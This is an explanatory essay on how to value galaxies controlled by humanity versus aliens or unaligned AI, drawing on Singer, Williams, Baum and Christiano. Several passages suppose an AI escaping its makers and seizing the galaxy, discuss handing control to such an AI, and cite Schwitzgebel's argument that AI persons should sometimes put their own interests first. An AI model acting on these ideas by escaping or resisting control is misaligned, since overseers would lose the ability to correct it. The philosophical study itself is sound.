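# Impartial and human-centred views on the value of non-human civilizations

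## The comparison and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers and people who study the long-term future compare the value of human and non-human civilizations. They ask how good the universe would be if aliens or artificial intelligences, rather than people, came to control large parts of it. The answer affects practical choices, because how bad human extinction or an AI takeover would be depends partly on who would use the stars and planets afterwards and what they would do with them.

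A lifeless galaxy of about a hundred billion stars could come under the control of any of three groups or agents. The first is humanity's chosen successors, who could be biological descendants or digital minds that people designed after long deliberation. The second is a species that evolved on a distant planet and reached the galaxy first. The third is an AI that escaped its makers' control, spread from Earth and took the galaxy for purposes nobody gave it. Each would start with the same matter and energy, and could turn them into cities, music, happy minds, miserable minds or scrap. How good would each one's use of the galaxy be?

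That question leaves out how the controller gained control. If the AI killed everyone on Earth in the process, that would be a terrible wrong, and anyone deciding whether to risk it would have to take it into account. But the deaths of eight billion people and the later history of a hundred billion stars have to be judged separately, and a person can be sure about the first while having very little idea about the second.

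### Own control, foreign control and r

Own control means control by humanity or by successors that humanity has chosen after reflection. Foreign control means control by any other agents, such as aliens or an unaligned AI. The distinction doesn't depend on biology. If people think for a thousand years and then hand the galaxy to a society of digital minds, that is own control. Using an AI that faithfully does what people want is also own control, because the people directing it remain in charge. If a company loses control of its AI and the AI takes the galaxy, that is foreign control, even if the AI learned everything it knows from human writing. Two people can both hope for a galaxy full of flourishing digital minds and still disagree about whether to let the first powerful AI decide what goes into it.

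An unaligned AI is an AI that is not trying to do what the humans responsible for it want. This definition includes very different kinds of AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is an online essay that doubts whether human control would be clearly better than control by such AIs by utilitarian standards. In the discussion of the essay, its author compares unaligned AIs to employees, who don't share their employer's exact preferences but are docile and fit into the surrounding culture. One critic had pictured much stranger minds, and suspected that a mild enough reading of "unaligned" would describe a world where alignment work had gone fairly well. People who picture such different machines will disagree about the value of a galaxy run by unaligned AIs even if they agree on every moral question.

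A single number expresses the comparison. The relative value of foreign control, r, is

r = (expected value of a unit of resources under foreign control) ÷ (expected value of the same unit under own control)

where "expected value" means the average over the ways things might go, with each weighted by its probability.

If r is 1, a galaxy is worth as much under foreign control as under human control, and someone who cares only about how it is used has no reason to mind who gets it. If r is 0.2, five galaxies under foreign control are worth one under human control. If r is 0, a galaxy under foreign control is worth no more than an empty one. If r is below 0, it is worse than an empty one, which could happen if an AI built enormous numbers of worker minds and let them suffer because suffering made them efficient. At an r of −0.5, each galaxy the AI took would cancel half the value of a galaxy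 under human control.

Much thinking about AI risk puts r close to 0, often without arguing the point. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that concentrates on avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI. Takeover, unlike extinction, would leave a powerful and active non-human successor, so putting the two in the same class assumes that the successor's activity is worth about nothing. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes this assumption explicit when it outlines the argument it goes on to question, one step of which is that the outcomes such systems aim for will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". The phrase "by human lights" specifies a standard, and somebody might use another.

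Because r is an average, an r of 0.2 could describe a controller that is certain to achieve a fifth as much value as humanity would, or one with a one-in-five chance of doing as well as humanity and a four-in-five chance of achieving nothing. Aliens and unaligned AIs may need separate figures for r, as there is no obvious reason why an evolved species and a machine trained by engineers should use a galaxy equally well.

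Own control is not an upper limit on value, so r can be above 1. The denominator is a forecast of what humanity and its chosen heirs would actually do, and people don't spend most of their money on making the world better. Most are happy to eat meat, though many of them dislike the suffering it causes. If people carried habits like these into space, some foreign civilization could do better than humanity.

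The ratio r also needs a positive denominator. If human control of the galaxy were worth −10 and control by a non-human civilization −20, r would be 2, just as it would if non-human control were twice as good rather than twice as bad. Anyone who expects human control to do more harm than good therefore has to compare the two values directly.

### Whose welfare, whose control, whose standard

A parochial view gives extra weight to humanity, its descendants or the judge's own values, and an impartial view does not. "Parochial" is not meant as a criticism here. Someone thinking about the galaxy's future has to settle whose welfare counts, who should be in control, and whose standard determines how good the result is. People often confuse these questions, and the same person can be impartial about one and parochial about another.

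A person can be impartial about welfare but parochial about control. For example, an engineer might believe that an AI's joy, if it has any, counts exactly as much as a human's, yet insist out of caution that humans keep control of the galaxy. People don't yet know what makes a life worth living, and as long as they stay in charge, they can keep working it out and fill the galaxy with AIs later if that turns out to be best.

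Now suppose a settler on a remote moon cares only about human welfare. Alien administrators offer to run the colony, and he votes for them because their hospitals are better than the human government's and their courts are fairer. He is parochial about welfare but not about control, since he doesn't mind which species rules as long as the humans do well.

The standard of value is harder to see, because people seldom notice that they are using one. Suppose a woman holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. She gives alien pleasure full weight and is content for aliens to keep their galaxy. When she visits, she finds that they have covered it with monuments. They take no pleasure in the monuments but, after ten thousand years of reflection, regard them as the whole point of existence. She rates the galaxy near zero, while they rate it near perfect. Her verdict rests entirely on her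 own idea of the good, even though she hasn't discounted anyone's welfare or tried to take anything from the aliens.

Something similar happened in the debate over *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The essay evaluates outcomes partly by total utilitarianism, the theory that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. One commenter objected that he ultimately cared about the preferences he would endorse on reflection, not a simple version of that theory. He thought other humans who reflected were more likely than AIs to arrive at preferences like his. The debate was therefore partly about what the future would hold and partly about which standard to judge it by.

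Agreement on all three matters still doesn't guarantee agreement on r. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, describes a quarrel of this kind in *Cosmopolitan value* (2017). The essay concerns the view that strange beings may have lives worth valuing even before anyone understands them. An alien civilization might look bizarre at first, he writes, but people who came to understand it would see a galaxy "no less to be valued than our own". People who hold this view tend to suspect that anyone unwilling to let AIs find their own path is prejudiced in favour of carbon-based life. Some alignment theorists answer that they hold the view too, and would be delighted by a weird civilization of non-organic beings enjoying life in unfamiliar ways, but they don't expect one from a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky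 presents this as a disagreement about predictions, not values. That seems right for the people he describes, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement between the woman and the monument builders, who both know exactly what is in the galaxy.

### Deserving concern and choosing well

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Dogs are moral patients on most views, and thermostats aren't. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, similarly describes the puzzle of moral status as the question of what it takes to matter morally for your own sake.

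Whether an agent is a moral patient is a separate question from whether it would be a good custodian of a galaxy, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary on his post, distinguishes an AI whose preferences are morally desirable from an AI that can suffer in ways that call for concern. It defines "desirable" as agreement with human values, which is narrower than necessary. An agent's fitness as a custodian depends on whether it would be a good thing if the agent got what it wanted, and a reader can judge that by any standard.

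A being can have one of the two properties and completely lack the other. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could be conscious and feel something like agony when a factory shuts down. It would be wrong to torment it for fun, but giving it the galaxy would be a disaster, since it would use the stars to make paperclips. In a milder human case, parents owe a two-year-old a great deal of care, but no one thinks that this entitles the child to hold public office.

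The reverse case is a machine with no inner life, for which nothing can go well or badly. Its one aim is to find barren planets, make them habitable, and settle them with creatures who live long, free and happy lives. Switching it off could not wrong the machine, though it could wrong the creatures who would have lived. Yet the machine might do more good with a galaxy than any moral patient would.

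If the paperclip maximizer is conscious and success makes it happy, its happiness adds to the value of the galaxy. On theories that value satisfied preferences, its success may count as well. How much this adds depends on how many such minds there are and what their lives are like. Even if they are moral patients, a galaxy arranged to suit them might be far less good than it could be.

According to the commentary, Christiano worried that too much sympathy for AI could lead people away from building the kind they have reason to want. He also thought people were too quick to compare AI to children, and that powerful corporations, which are largely indifferent to humans in general, were a more instructive comparison. The commentary objects that corporations have no experiences, so comparing AI to them could lead people to overlook suffering in machines that do. Both comparisons are loose. A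 parent's pride combines love for a child with confidence in what the child will do, but love for an AI could be appropriate even without that confidence.

Other philosophers also distinguish deserving moral concern from having the right goals, and their arguments depend on the distinction. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, defines an AI as aligned if its goals match human goals, and as a person if it has moral standing similar to a human's. He argues that designers should generally not make AI persons safe and aligned, because a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put its own interests first. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, distinguish the danger of creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity from the danger of mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration. They argue that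 if people create AIs that merit such consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both dangers at once.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

An agent-relative reason is a reason that refers back to the person who has it, such as a reason to help one's own child. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with the example of phoning a friend to cheer her up. The reason for the call might come from either of these principles, where p stands for any person and A for any act:

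- If A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A.
- If A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A.

The friendship is essential to the second principle but incidental to the first, under which calling a stranger would be just as worthwhile if it produced as much happiness. The only formal difference is that p appears again in the second principle's "if" clause, which makes that principle agent-relative. Philip Pettit, another philosopher, describes the same feature by saying that one can't fully state an agent-relative reason without a pronoun that refers back to the person, as in "it would benefit *his* children".

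The phone call example can be adapted to the galaxy. One principle might be that p has reason to promote A if A will fill a galaxy with flourishing lives. Another might be that p has reason to promote A if A will give the galaxy to p's own species. If a human and an alien both accept the second principle, each wants the galaxy for its own species, even though they hold the same principle. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, called a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

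Suppose the human and the alien agree on the facts and judge by the same agent-neutral standard, and that both species would do some good with the galaxy. If the human calculates that alien control is worth 0.2 of human control, the alien, taking alien control as the baseline, must get 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for human control. Both then agree that human control is better, and the alien ought to hope that the humans win. With an agent-relative standard, each can value the other's control at 0.2 of their own without either making a mistake. The value of r then depends on who is judging, much as "my children" refers to different children depending on who is speaking.

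Favouring humans need not be agent-relative. Someone might hold that any agent p has reason to promote A if A will benefit a human. The "if" clause does not mention p, so the principle gives aliens a reason to benefit humans too. Someone who accepts it thinks humans matter more, whoever is judging. Favouring humans because they are fellow humans is agent-relative, since aliens do not share that reason.

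### Four standards

The figure a person should give for r depends on what they expect to happen in the galaxy and on the standard by which they judge it. On the impartial view, equally good lives count equally, whatever the species, origin or location of those who live them. Species loyalty gives humans special weight because they are fellow humans, not because of some capacity they have. A concern for minds descended from humanity extends this special weight to those minds, which might include uploaded people or AIs that grew out of human culture but would not include an unrelated species. The fourth standard is a person's or group's own reflective values, meaning what they would value after learning more and thinking longer, by standards they accept. These values may include a concern for strangers of every kind.

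## The view that equal flourishing counts equally wherever it occurs

A woman on Earth and a creature under the ice of a distant moon might both have long, absorbing and happy lives. Anyone explaining why the woman's life is good would mention her friends, her work, her pleasures and her freedom from pain. They wouldn't mention how many chromosomes she has or how far she lives from the centre of the galaxy. If the creature's life contains the same good things to the same degree, it's hard to see why it would be a worse life. The impartial view turns this thought into an argument:

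- What makes a life good is some feature of that life.
- Being human and coming from Earth are not features of that kind.
- So equally good lives count equally, whatever the species or origin of those who live them.

The premises show that being human doesn't make a life better, but they leave open whether a good human life might count for more than an equally good alien one. A father can admit that his daughter is no happier than the girl next door and still give his daughter's happiness more weight. Someone loyal to humanity can reason the same way about humans and aliens. To conclude that equally good lives count equally, the impartialist has to add the premise that only how good a life is affects how much it counts, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

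### Sidgwick and Singer

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The universe has no point of view, so he seems to have meant a judgment that is the same whoever makes it, and which therefore can't refer to "my child" or "my species".

In *All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1974) quotes Sidgwick in support of equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests deserve the same weight whoever has them. Singer starts with equality among humans, and argues that it can't mean all humans are alike, because people differ in strength, intelligence and kindness. It can't rest on the races and sexes having the same average abilities either, because that would leave no objection to a society that put the interests of people with an IQ above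 100 ahead of everyone else's. He concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, and doesn't depend on their abilities. He then asks how superior intelligence could entitle humans to exploit animals if it doesn't entitle one human to use another. The only boundary he accepts is sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented.

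Singer was writing about farm and laboratory animals, but his reasoning applies just as well to creatures from other planets. It would also protect humans who met aliens, since the aliens would probably belong to a much older and more advanced civilization. In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Seth Baum (2010) asks people who excuse eating animals because humans are superior whether they would let superior extraterrestrials eat humans for the same reason. Someone who accepts equal consideration can object both to eating animals and to eating humans.

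Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. A pig can't vote, as Singer points out, so it makes no sense to talk of its right to vote. Similarly, giving equal weight to the interests of an alien that breathes methane wouldn't require giving it a share of the oxygen.

In a later essay, *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016) argues that pleasure should count equally across locations as well as species, because the species and place anyone is born into are an arbitrary coincidence. He still accepts plenty of unequal behaviour. He might carry his neighbour's groceries but not those of a stranger in another city, because the neighbour is within reach. He would typically save a human before a chicken, because humans live longer and have more complex minds, and so usually have more good experience to lose. But he wouldn't let a chicken suffer immensely for a meal when there was a perfectly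 good vegan one.

The appeal to coincidence is weaker than it seems. Which children a parent has is also a coincidence, yet few parents conclude that they should care about all children equally. An impartialist can reply that children do better when someone in particular looks after them, which justifies parents in favouring their own without making any one child's welfare more important. A similar reply can justify much everyday favouring of humans, since people live near other humans and know what they need. But it doesn't justify giving humans a galaxy that aliens would use just as well.

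Singer's argument is strongest against people who rank beings by ability. It has less force against someone who favours humans simply as fellow humans, since that person doesn't claim that humans are cleverer. Singer replies that racists favour their own race in the same way. It is hard to say whether the comparison is fair, not least because, as the philosopher Bernard Williams objected, people have no cosmic point of view to judge from.

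### Which alien lives are good

Two people can accept the argument so far and still disagree about which aliens have good lives, because it leaves open what makes a life good.

Hedonists think that a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasant experience than unpleasant. Baum holds a version of this view, summed up as "if it feels good, it is good". The feeling need not be a crude or momentary pleasure, and he notes that some people find that periods of adversity improve their lives overall. He cares only about experience because it gives a being grounds to be glad that it exists. An ecosystem can't enjoy existing, however splendid it may look to a visitor. Objective-list theorists, by contrast, think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and art, are good for those who have them even if they bring no pleasure.

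A species of long-lived mathematicians might prove theorems no human could follow and keep promises to one another across thousands of years, but feel neither pleasure nor pain. Only a bare sense of what to do next would move them from one task to another. A hedonist would say that nothing good or bad ever happens to them, and that a galaxy full of them is worth no more than an empty one, but an objective-list theorist might count their lives among the best anywhere.

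Hedonists and objective-list theorists would differ over creatures that lie on a warm seabed for four hundred years, deeply contented the whole time, but make no art, learn nothing and barely notice one another. A hedonist would think a galaxy of these creatures very good. An objective-list theorist would value their contentment, if pleasure is on the list, but regret that they had so little else.

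If each species were as numerous as humans would have been, and the seabed creatures were happier than humans, the hedonist would set r at 0 for the mathematicians and above 1 for the seabed creatures. The objective-list theorist might put the mathematicians well ahead. Neither theorist gives aliens less weight because they are aliens. Whether real aliens would resemble the mathematicians, the seabed creatures or neither is a question of fact.

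The wording of the list also matters. A species without eyes or ears will do badly on a list that includes paintings and music. It might do very well on one that includes skilled creation and the appreciation of beauty, for example by composing elaborate sequences of smells. A list that humans draw up from their own lives could therefore favour humans, even when used by someone who sincerely believes that equally good lives count equally. The remedy is to ask why each item is good and list that reason instead of the human example.

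If satisfying an agent's goals is good in itself, the mathematicians do well whenever they get the proofs they wanted, even if they feel nothing about them.

Some moral views treat all species alike because they don't consider the quality of lives. Baum describes one in which undisturbed lifeless places have value, which decreases when life or AI intrudes. Anyone who valued only such places would want the galaxy to stay empty. Own control would then have negative value, so r would not be useful for comparing it with foreign control.

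### Equally good lives and unequal galaxies

An impartialist who thinks alien lives are as good as human ones needn't think aliens would do as much good with a galaxy as humans would, because the amount of good also depends on how many lives there are and how long the civilization lasts.

Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation, according to Baum. Catching the rest would require a Dyson swarm, which is a set of structures surrounding the star. Suppose that humans would build a swarm around every star in a galaxy, while aliens whose lives are exactly as good would settle only one Earth-like planet per star. If the number of lives is proportional to the energy captured, the alien galaxy would hold one two-billionth as many lives, and r would be 0.0000000005. If the aliens built the swarms and humans stayed on planets, r would be two billion.

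How long a civilization lasts can matter in the same way. Baum expects stars to keep shining for about a hundred trillion years. If aliens built as much as humans would, but their civilization collapsed after one trillion years, it would contain about a hundredth of the possible lives, so r would be about 0.01.

The controllers may also be a small part of the population. A million happy aliens could run a galaxy with a trillion miserable servants. Equal consideration covers the servants, so the controllers' excellent lives would do little to make up for the servants' misery.

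A person who thinks equally good lives count equally therefore needs a further assumption about what civilizations actually do to conclude that control by one civilization would be as valuable as control by another. The online post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this assumption the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. It holds roughly that a space-faring civilization founded by humanity would produce about as much utility as one founded by anyone else. According to the post, earlier work on aliens barely examined this comparison, though it matters for judging how bad human extinction would be.

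The hypothesis is a prediction, and an impartialist can reject it without prejudice against aliens or AI. Many people who judge by utilitarian standards expect very little of a galaxy run by an unaligned AI, and *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the paperclip maximizer plays a large part in this. Its evidence is a Twitter poll by its author, which is weak support. But if the suspicion is right, these people expect little because they imagine a machine that would create hardly any welfare, not because they discount the welfare of machines.

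### Totals and averages

Impartialists also need a way to combine the welfare of many individuals into one figure. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, offers several. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of individuals.

If 100 humans, each with a welfare of 8, are added to a universe of 900 aliens, each with a welfare of 10, total welfare rises from 9,000 to 9,800 and average welfare falls from 10 to 9.8. The addition makes the universe better on the total view but worse on the average view, even though every human has a good life and no alien has lost anything. Adding 100 aliens with a welfare of 8 instead would have the same effects, so neither view is biased against humans.

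Total and average welfare can rank two controllers in opposite orders. Suppose a galaxy in an otherwise lifeless universe would hold 10 billion lives at welfare 10 under own control, or 200 billion lives at welfare 1 under foreign control. Total welfare is then 100 billion under own control and 200 billion under foreign control, so r is 2. Average welfare is 10 under own control and 1 under foreign control, so r is 0.1.

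The average view also makes r depend on who else is in the universe. Suppose a spare planet could hold either 100 humans with a welfare of 8 or 100 members of a foreign species with a welfare of 9. On the total view, r is 900 ÷ 800, or 1.125, whoever else exists. On the average view, if there are 900 distant aliens with a welfare of 5, the humans would raise the average by 0.3 and the foreign species would raise it by 0.4, so r is about 1.33. If the distant aliens instead have a welfare of 10, the humans would lower the average by 0.2 and the foreign species would lower it by 0.1. The planet would then be better empty, and dividing one loss by the other would give an r of 0.5, which would wrongly imply that humans were the better choice.

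On the average view, we therefore couldn't say whether a new human settlement was good without knowing how happy people were in galaxies that no one from Earth will ever visit. That seems a strong reason to doubt the view. The total view also has the well-known problem of ranking a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with wonderful lives. Anyone uneasy about preferring the 200 billion lives at welfare 1 is responding to this problem.

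### Doing as one would be done by

The golden rule, which is to treat others as you would want them to treat you, can also support concern for aliens. In *The golden rule*, Paul Christiano (2014) uses it to explain why he cares so much about creating future people. He treats their preferences for coming into existence as he would want his own to be treated. He acknowledges that it is difficult for this view to account for the preferences of people who don't exist and may never exist.

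In 2018 Christiano wrote that he wants to relieve suffering even when the people he helps have little to offer in return, largely because he would have wanted their help if the situations had been reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth exploit the people of Alpha Centauri, much as he would hesitate to let one country exploit another. He then suggests that an AI that humans can't easily align may be in roughly the same position relative to humans as aliens are. Humans happened to exist first, and can decide whether the AI ever exists. If the alternative were a serious risk of extinction, or of an AI that nobody would be happy with, a considerate species might prefer to hand control to something utterly alien.

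Christiano makes the reversal more exact with a case that he admits is outlandish. Suppose that every civilization about to build powerful AI instead simulated the evolution of life until a new civilization appeared, then showed these people the real world and handed it over to them. Each civilization would give up its home and gain another by escaping from somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks that this would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% chance of extinction. Selfish civilizations could cheat by keeping their own planet and taking a second one, so before handing over control, the simulators would check whether the simulated people would do the same for others.

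This argument relies on symmetry. Christiano would find it extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilizations as humanity, because nobody would then have a reason to expect in advance more good from one than from the other. He accepts that there are almost certainly differences. An AI that engineers trained to do paid work did not come from the distribution of evolved civilizations. Aliens fit the argument better because they too would have evolved, but the ones humanity is most likely to meet may be those that expand most aggressively, and they could be unrepresentative of the rest.

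Without symmetry, imagining yourself in the other's place would justify too many claims. A paperclip maximizer would also like to be given a galaxy. If wanting one were enough, the golden rule would require people to give galaxies to any agent capable of wanting one. The rule needs some prior judgment about which wants deserve that sort of respect, and in the shuffle the resemblance between the civilizations provides it.

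Even where symmetry holds, the golden rule doesn't fully commit us to the impartial view. In *The Golden Rule*, Cofnas lists three claims that various philosophers from Hobbes to Parfit have made about the rule: that it is the cornerstone of morality in many cultures, that it affirms impartiality, and that evolution can't explain away its wide acceptance. Cofnas reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on all three. But a mother who feeds her own children first may be content for other mothers to do the same. She is partial, even though she treats others as she would want them to treat her. A human who wants the galaxy for humans, and wouldn't blame an alien for wanting it for aliens, is in the same position. The rule does count against enslaving the aliens, since no human would want to be their slave.

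It is also unclear whether aliens would recognise the rule. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that it may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Perhaps it is, but if humans came to accept it because cooperation benefits neighbours of roughly equal strength, its popularity on Earth is little evidence of whether a mind that has never had neighbours would accept it.

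In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs Extending Your Concern* (2025), Schwitzgebel draws on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi to propose that people start with the concern they already have for those near them and extend it to those further away. He thinks this is better than golden-rule thinking, both empirically and ethically, though he doesn't think golden-rule thinking is exactly bad. Extension has an advantage with very strange aliens, because a person may have no idea what they would want if they were a seabed creature but can still notice that the creature suffers and that they already care about suffering closer to home. They still need to find some likeness between the alien and those they already care about, and they might not find one with the unfeeling mathematicians.

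Even if the golden rule succeeds, it mainly guides behaviour. People might owe it to a neighbouring species to leave its home galaxy alone even if humans would do three times as much good there. This obligation wouldn't raise r, which measures only what results from the resources. Christiano treats the rule as an intuition that comes before any sorting into values and policies. He grants that the intuition would be weaker evidence about what is valuable if a theory of rational decision explained it.

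### Giving way to a civilization that does more good

Baum (2010) considers what would happen if two civilizations met and one or both held what he calls universalist ethics, which values everyone equally, human or extraterrestrial. The civilizations might ignore each other, cooperate, or fight to win, or one might be willing to sacrifice itself. The outcome depends on whether they need the same resources to produce what they value, whether they value the same things, whether they are equally efficient at producing them, and whether one could destroy the other.

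Impartial aliens might still harm humanity. Baum suggests that aliens who care about good experience wherever it occurs, and who are capable of far more of it than humans are, might destroy humanity to make room for better lives. The same reasoning leads an impartial human to save a person before a chicken. Aliens who cared about ecosystems might destroy humanity to protect Earth's forests. Humans could attack aliens for similar reasons. The aliens might also decide that helping humanity wasn't worth the trouble and leave it alone.

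Baum then applies this reasoning to humanity. If humans learned that the aliens were much more capable of good experience, they could destroy themselves to make room for the aliens to have more of it. If the aliens also valued flourishing ecosystems and believed that humans were better at looking after them, each civilization would want to disappear for the other's sake, and both might race to self-destruct first. Baum concedes that this may sound absurd, but he regards it as a logical consequence of some basic consequentialist views and as a case of sacrifice for the greater good. If both destroyed themselves at the same time, however, the galaxy would have neither the happy aliens nor the well-kept ecosystems, so the two civilizations would do better to communicate first.

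If humanity gave way to happier aliens, it would be sacrificing itself to what philosophers call a utility monster, a creature that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else does that sacrificing everyone to it would maximize welfare. Baum thinks the possibility of meeting aliens shows that the monster is more than hypothetical. The monster's claim rests on how much welfare it would gain, but some philosophers have discussed whether enhanced humans, or "post-persons", could have a higher moral standing than ordinary people, and *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* connects this debate with extraterrestrials. Higher standing could make an alien's headache matter more than an identical human one. Equal consideration rules that out, so an impartialist could defer only to aliens who would produce more good.

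Equal consideration alone doesn't commit anyone to self-destruction, because it concerns only how much each life counts when comparing outcomes. Baum adds consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. He defends it briefly, as he acknowledges, by arguing that torturing one person, however deplorable, shouldn't be out of the question if it would spare many others from torture. An impartialist can reject consequentialism. A surgeon may care equally about all her patients and still refuse to kill one for organs that would save five. She may also think that nobody has to starve just because a stranger would make better use of their food.

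"Sacrifice" is a misleading word because a civilization has no life to give up apart from the lives of its eight billion people. Most of them wouldn't volunteer, so anyone who carried out the plan would be killing people who hadn't agreed to die.

An impartialist who is also a consequentialist has to calculate how the humans' deaths would affect welfare. In the universe of 900 aliens and 100 humans, those deaths would reduce total welfare by 800. The total would end up higher only if the aliens used the vacant space for more than 80 extra lives at welfare 10. On a version of the average view that counts only those currently alive, the humans' disappearance would immediately raise the average from 9.8 to 10, even if the aliens never used the space.

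Handing over the real Earth would also give the recipients little, since almost all of the galaxy's energy is elsewhere. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose keeping Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and devoting the rest of the cosmos to producing as much moral value as possible. Even setting aside the whole solar system would take only one of the galaxy's roughly hundred billion stars. A strict maximizer would still want that star, and Baum and Owe offer their proposal as a balance between moral views. But anyone who gives even slight weight to the claims of the people already living here would consider one star very little to give up.

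An impartialist would find it much harder to refuse to give way over places that nobody has claimed. If aliens would produce three times as much flourishing as humans in an empty galaxy, r is 3, and the impartialist must regard human possession of that galaxy as the worse outcome. Nobody would need to die for the aliens to have it. Humans would still need good evidence before standing aside. Baum warns that extraterrestrials might present misinformation, and aliens who wanted a galaxy would have a motive to exaggerate how happy they would be in it. If humans stood aside and later discovered that the aliens had lied, humans could still settle any remaining stars.

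## Loyalty to the human species

Someone loyal to humanity can favour humans without thinking human lives are better, much as a father can put his own daughter first. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave shortly before his death in 2003. Critics call it speciesism, which Singer defines as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Director (2020) illustrates it with a choice between sparing a human or an animal the same amount of pain. A speciesist thinks there is a moral reason to spare the human, simply because she is human.

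### Williams's argument

Williams begins with the idea that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Most Renaissance writers accepted it. Some celebrated humans as the most perfect of creatures, while Luther thought them wretched but believed that their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Williams thinks that people who look at the night sky and conclude that human life is trivial still hold the idea that humans have a definite importance, though they believe they have given it up. They suppose that humanity has failed a cosmic test, and in his view there is no such test. He recalls that the philosopher Frank Ramsey was less impressed than his friends by the size of the universe.

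If there is no cosmic point of view, human affairs can be important only from the point of view of some creature. From the human point of view, they are very important. So people who put humans first may mean only that humans matter more to them, not that humans matter more in an absolute sense.

A critic can still ask why being human should be a reason to rescue someone when being white is no reason to give someone a job. Williams replies that racists and sexists seldom relied on the bare fact of race or sex once they had to defend themselves. They claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. Such claims would at least have been relevant if true, but they were false and served to protect the people who made them. People who favour humans, by contrast, say openly that they believe in human rights, and they don't offer some further fact about humans as the real reason.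 When rescuers hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they don't first ask how rational the occupants are. Williams admits that, despite this difference, favouring humans might still be a prejudice, one so deep that nobody can even invent an excuse for it.

Williams then puts the same question to critics such as Singer, who thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because humans tend to have greater self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. Williams asks why these properties should count if being human doesn't. The critic might answer that people prize them, but people prize humanity too. Or the critic might answer that a universe with rational creatures is simply better than one without, but that appeals again to cosmic importance. Either way, the critic's position is no better justified than that of someone who says "she's one of us".

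This works better as a defence of loyalty than as an attack on impartiality. If nothing has cosmic importance, someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs isn't making a mistake either. Course notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that humans who side with other animals are also judging from a human point of view. The philosopher Christopher Grau, who defends Williams, seems to accept this. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), he writes that Williams would have no real quarrel with a person who valued sentience and rationality but not humanity, and would only point out that the person's values were no better founded than his own.

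The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whom Grau quotes, thinks that they are better founded. On his view, the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about. Williams rejected reasons of that kind because he thought that a person's reasons must be ones they could reach by sound deliberation from what already moves them. Grau adds that even if Savulescu is right that such reasons exist, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. That's possible, but it would be a reason only for humans, while the reason to relieve pain could apply to anyone. An alien could have a reason to help a burning human because she is in pain, but the fact that she is human could only help the alien understand why other humans were running to help her.

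Williams also attacks the imaginary observer, used by many utilitarians, who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He says anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would notice happiness as well. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation, and compares the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who wouldn't agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But an impartial judge has to compare everyone's suffering, which doesn't require feeling it. A nurse deciding which of two patients to treat first doesn't have to feel their pain, and feeling it would probably make her decision worse.

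### The benevolent aliens

On Earth, no other species can argue with humans about how to live. Williams imagines the arrival of one that could. Hostile aliens would present no moral difficulty, because people would defend themselves. He finds it harder to know what to say about kindly aliens who would like to live at rather close quarters with humans and whose faces seethe with what look like worms.

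Williams's main case involves aliens who are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies for far longer than humans, and have learned that too much cultural independence or pride in one's species is destructive. They therefore propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters might organise under the slogan "Defend humanity", much as a Basque separatist might appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already have this idea of loyalty to their species, and that it explains why they give special consideration to human beings. They have not needed to spell it out because no other animal can appeal to its own species in reply.

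The collaborators would rely on moral principles that humans and aliens share. If the two species were too different to live together, the best they could do might be to agree not to attack each other and to keep their distance. But if they had to live together, and the aliens were right that tolerating human prejudices leads to instability and injustice, Williams thinks that anyone who recognises only the shared principles should agree to give the prejudices up.

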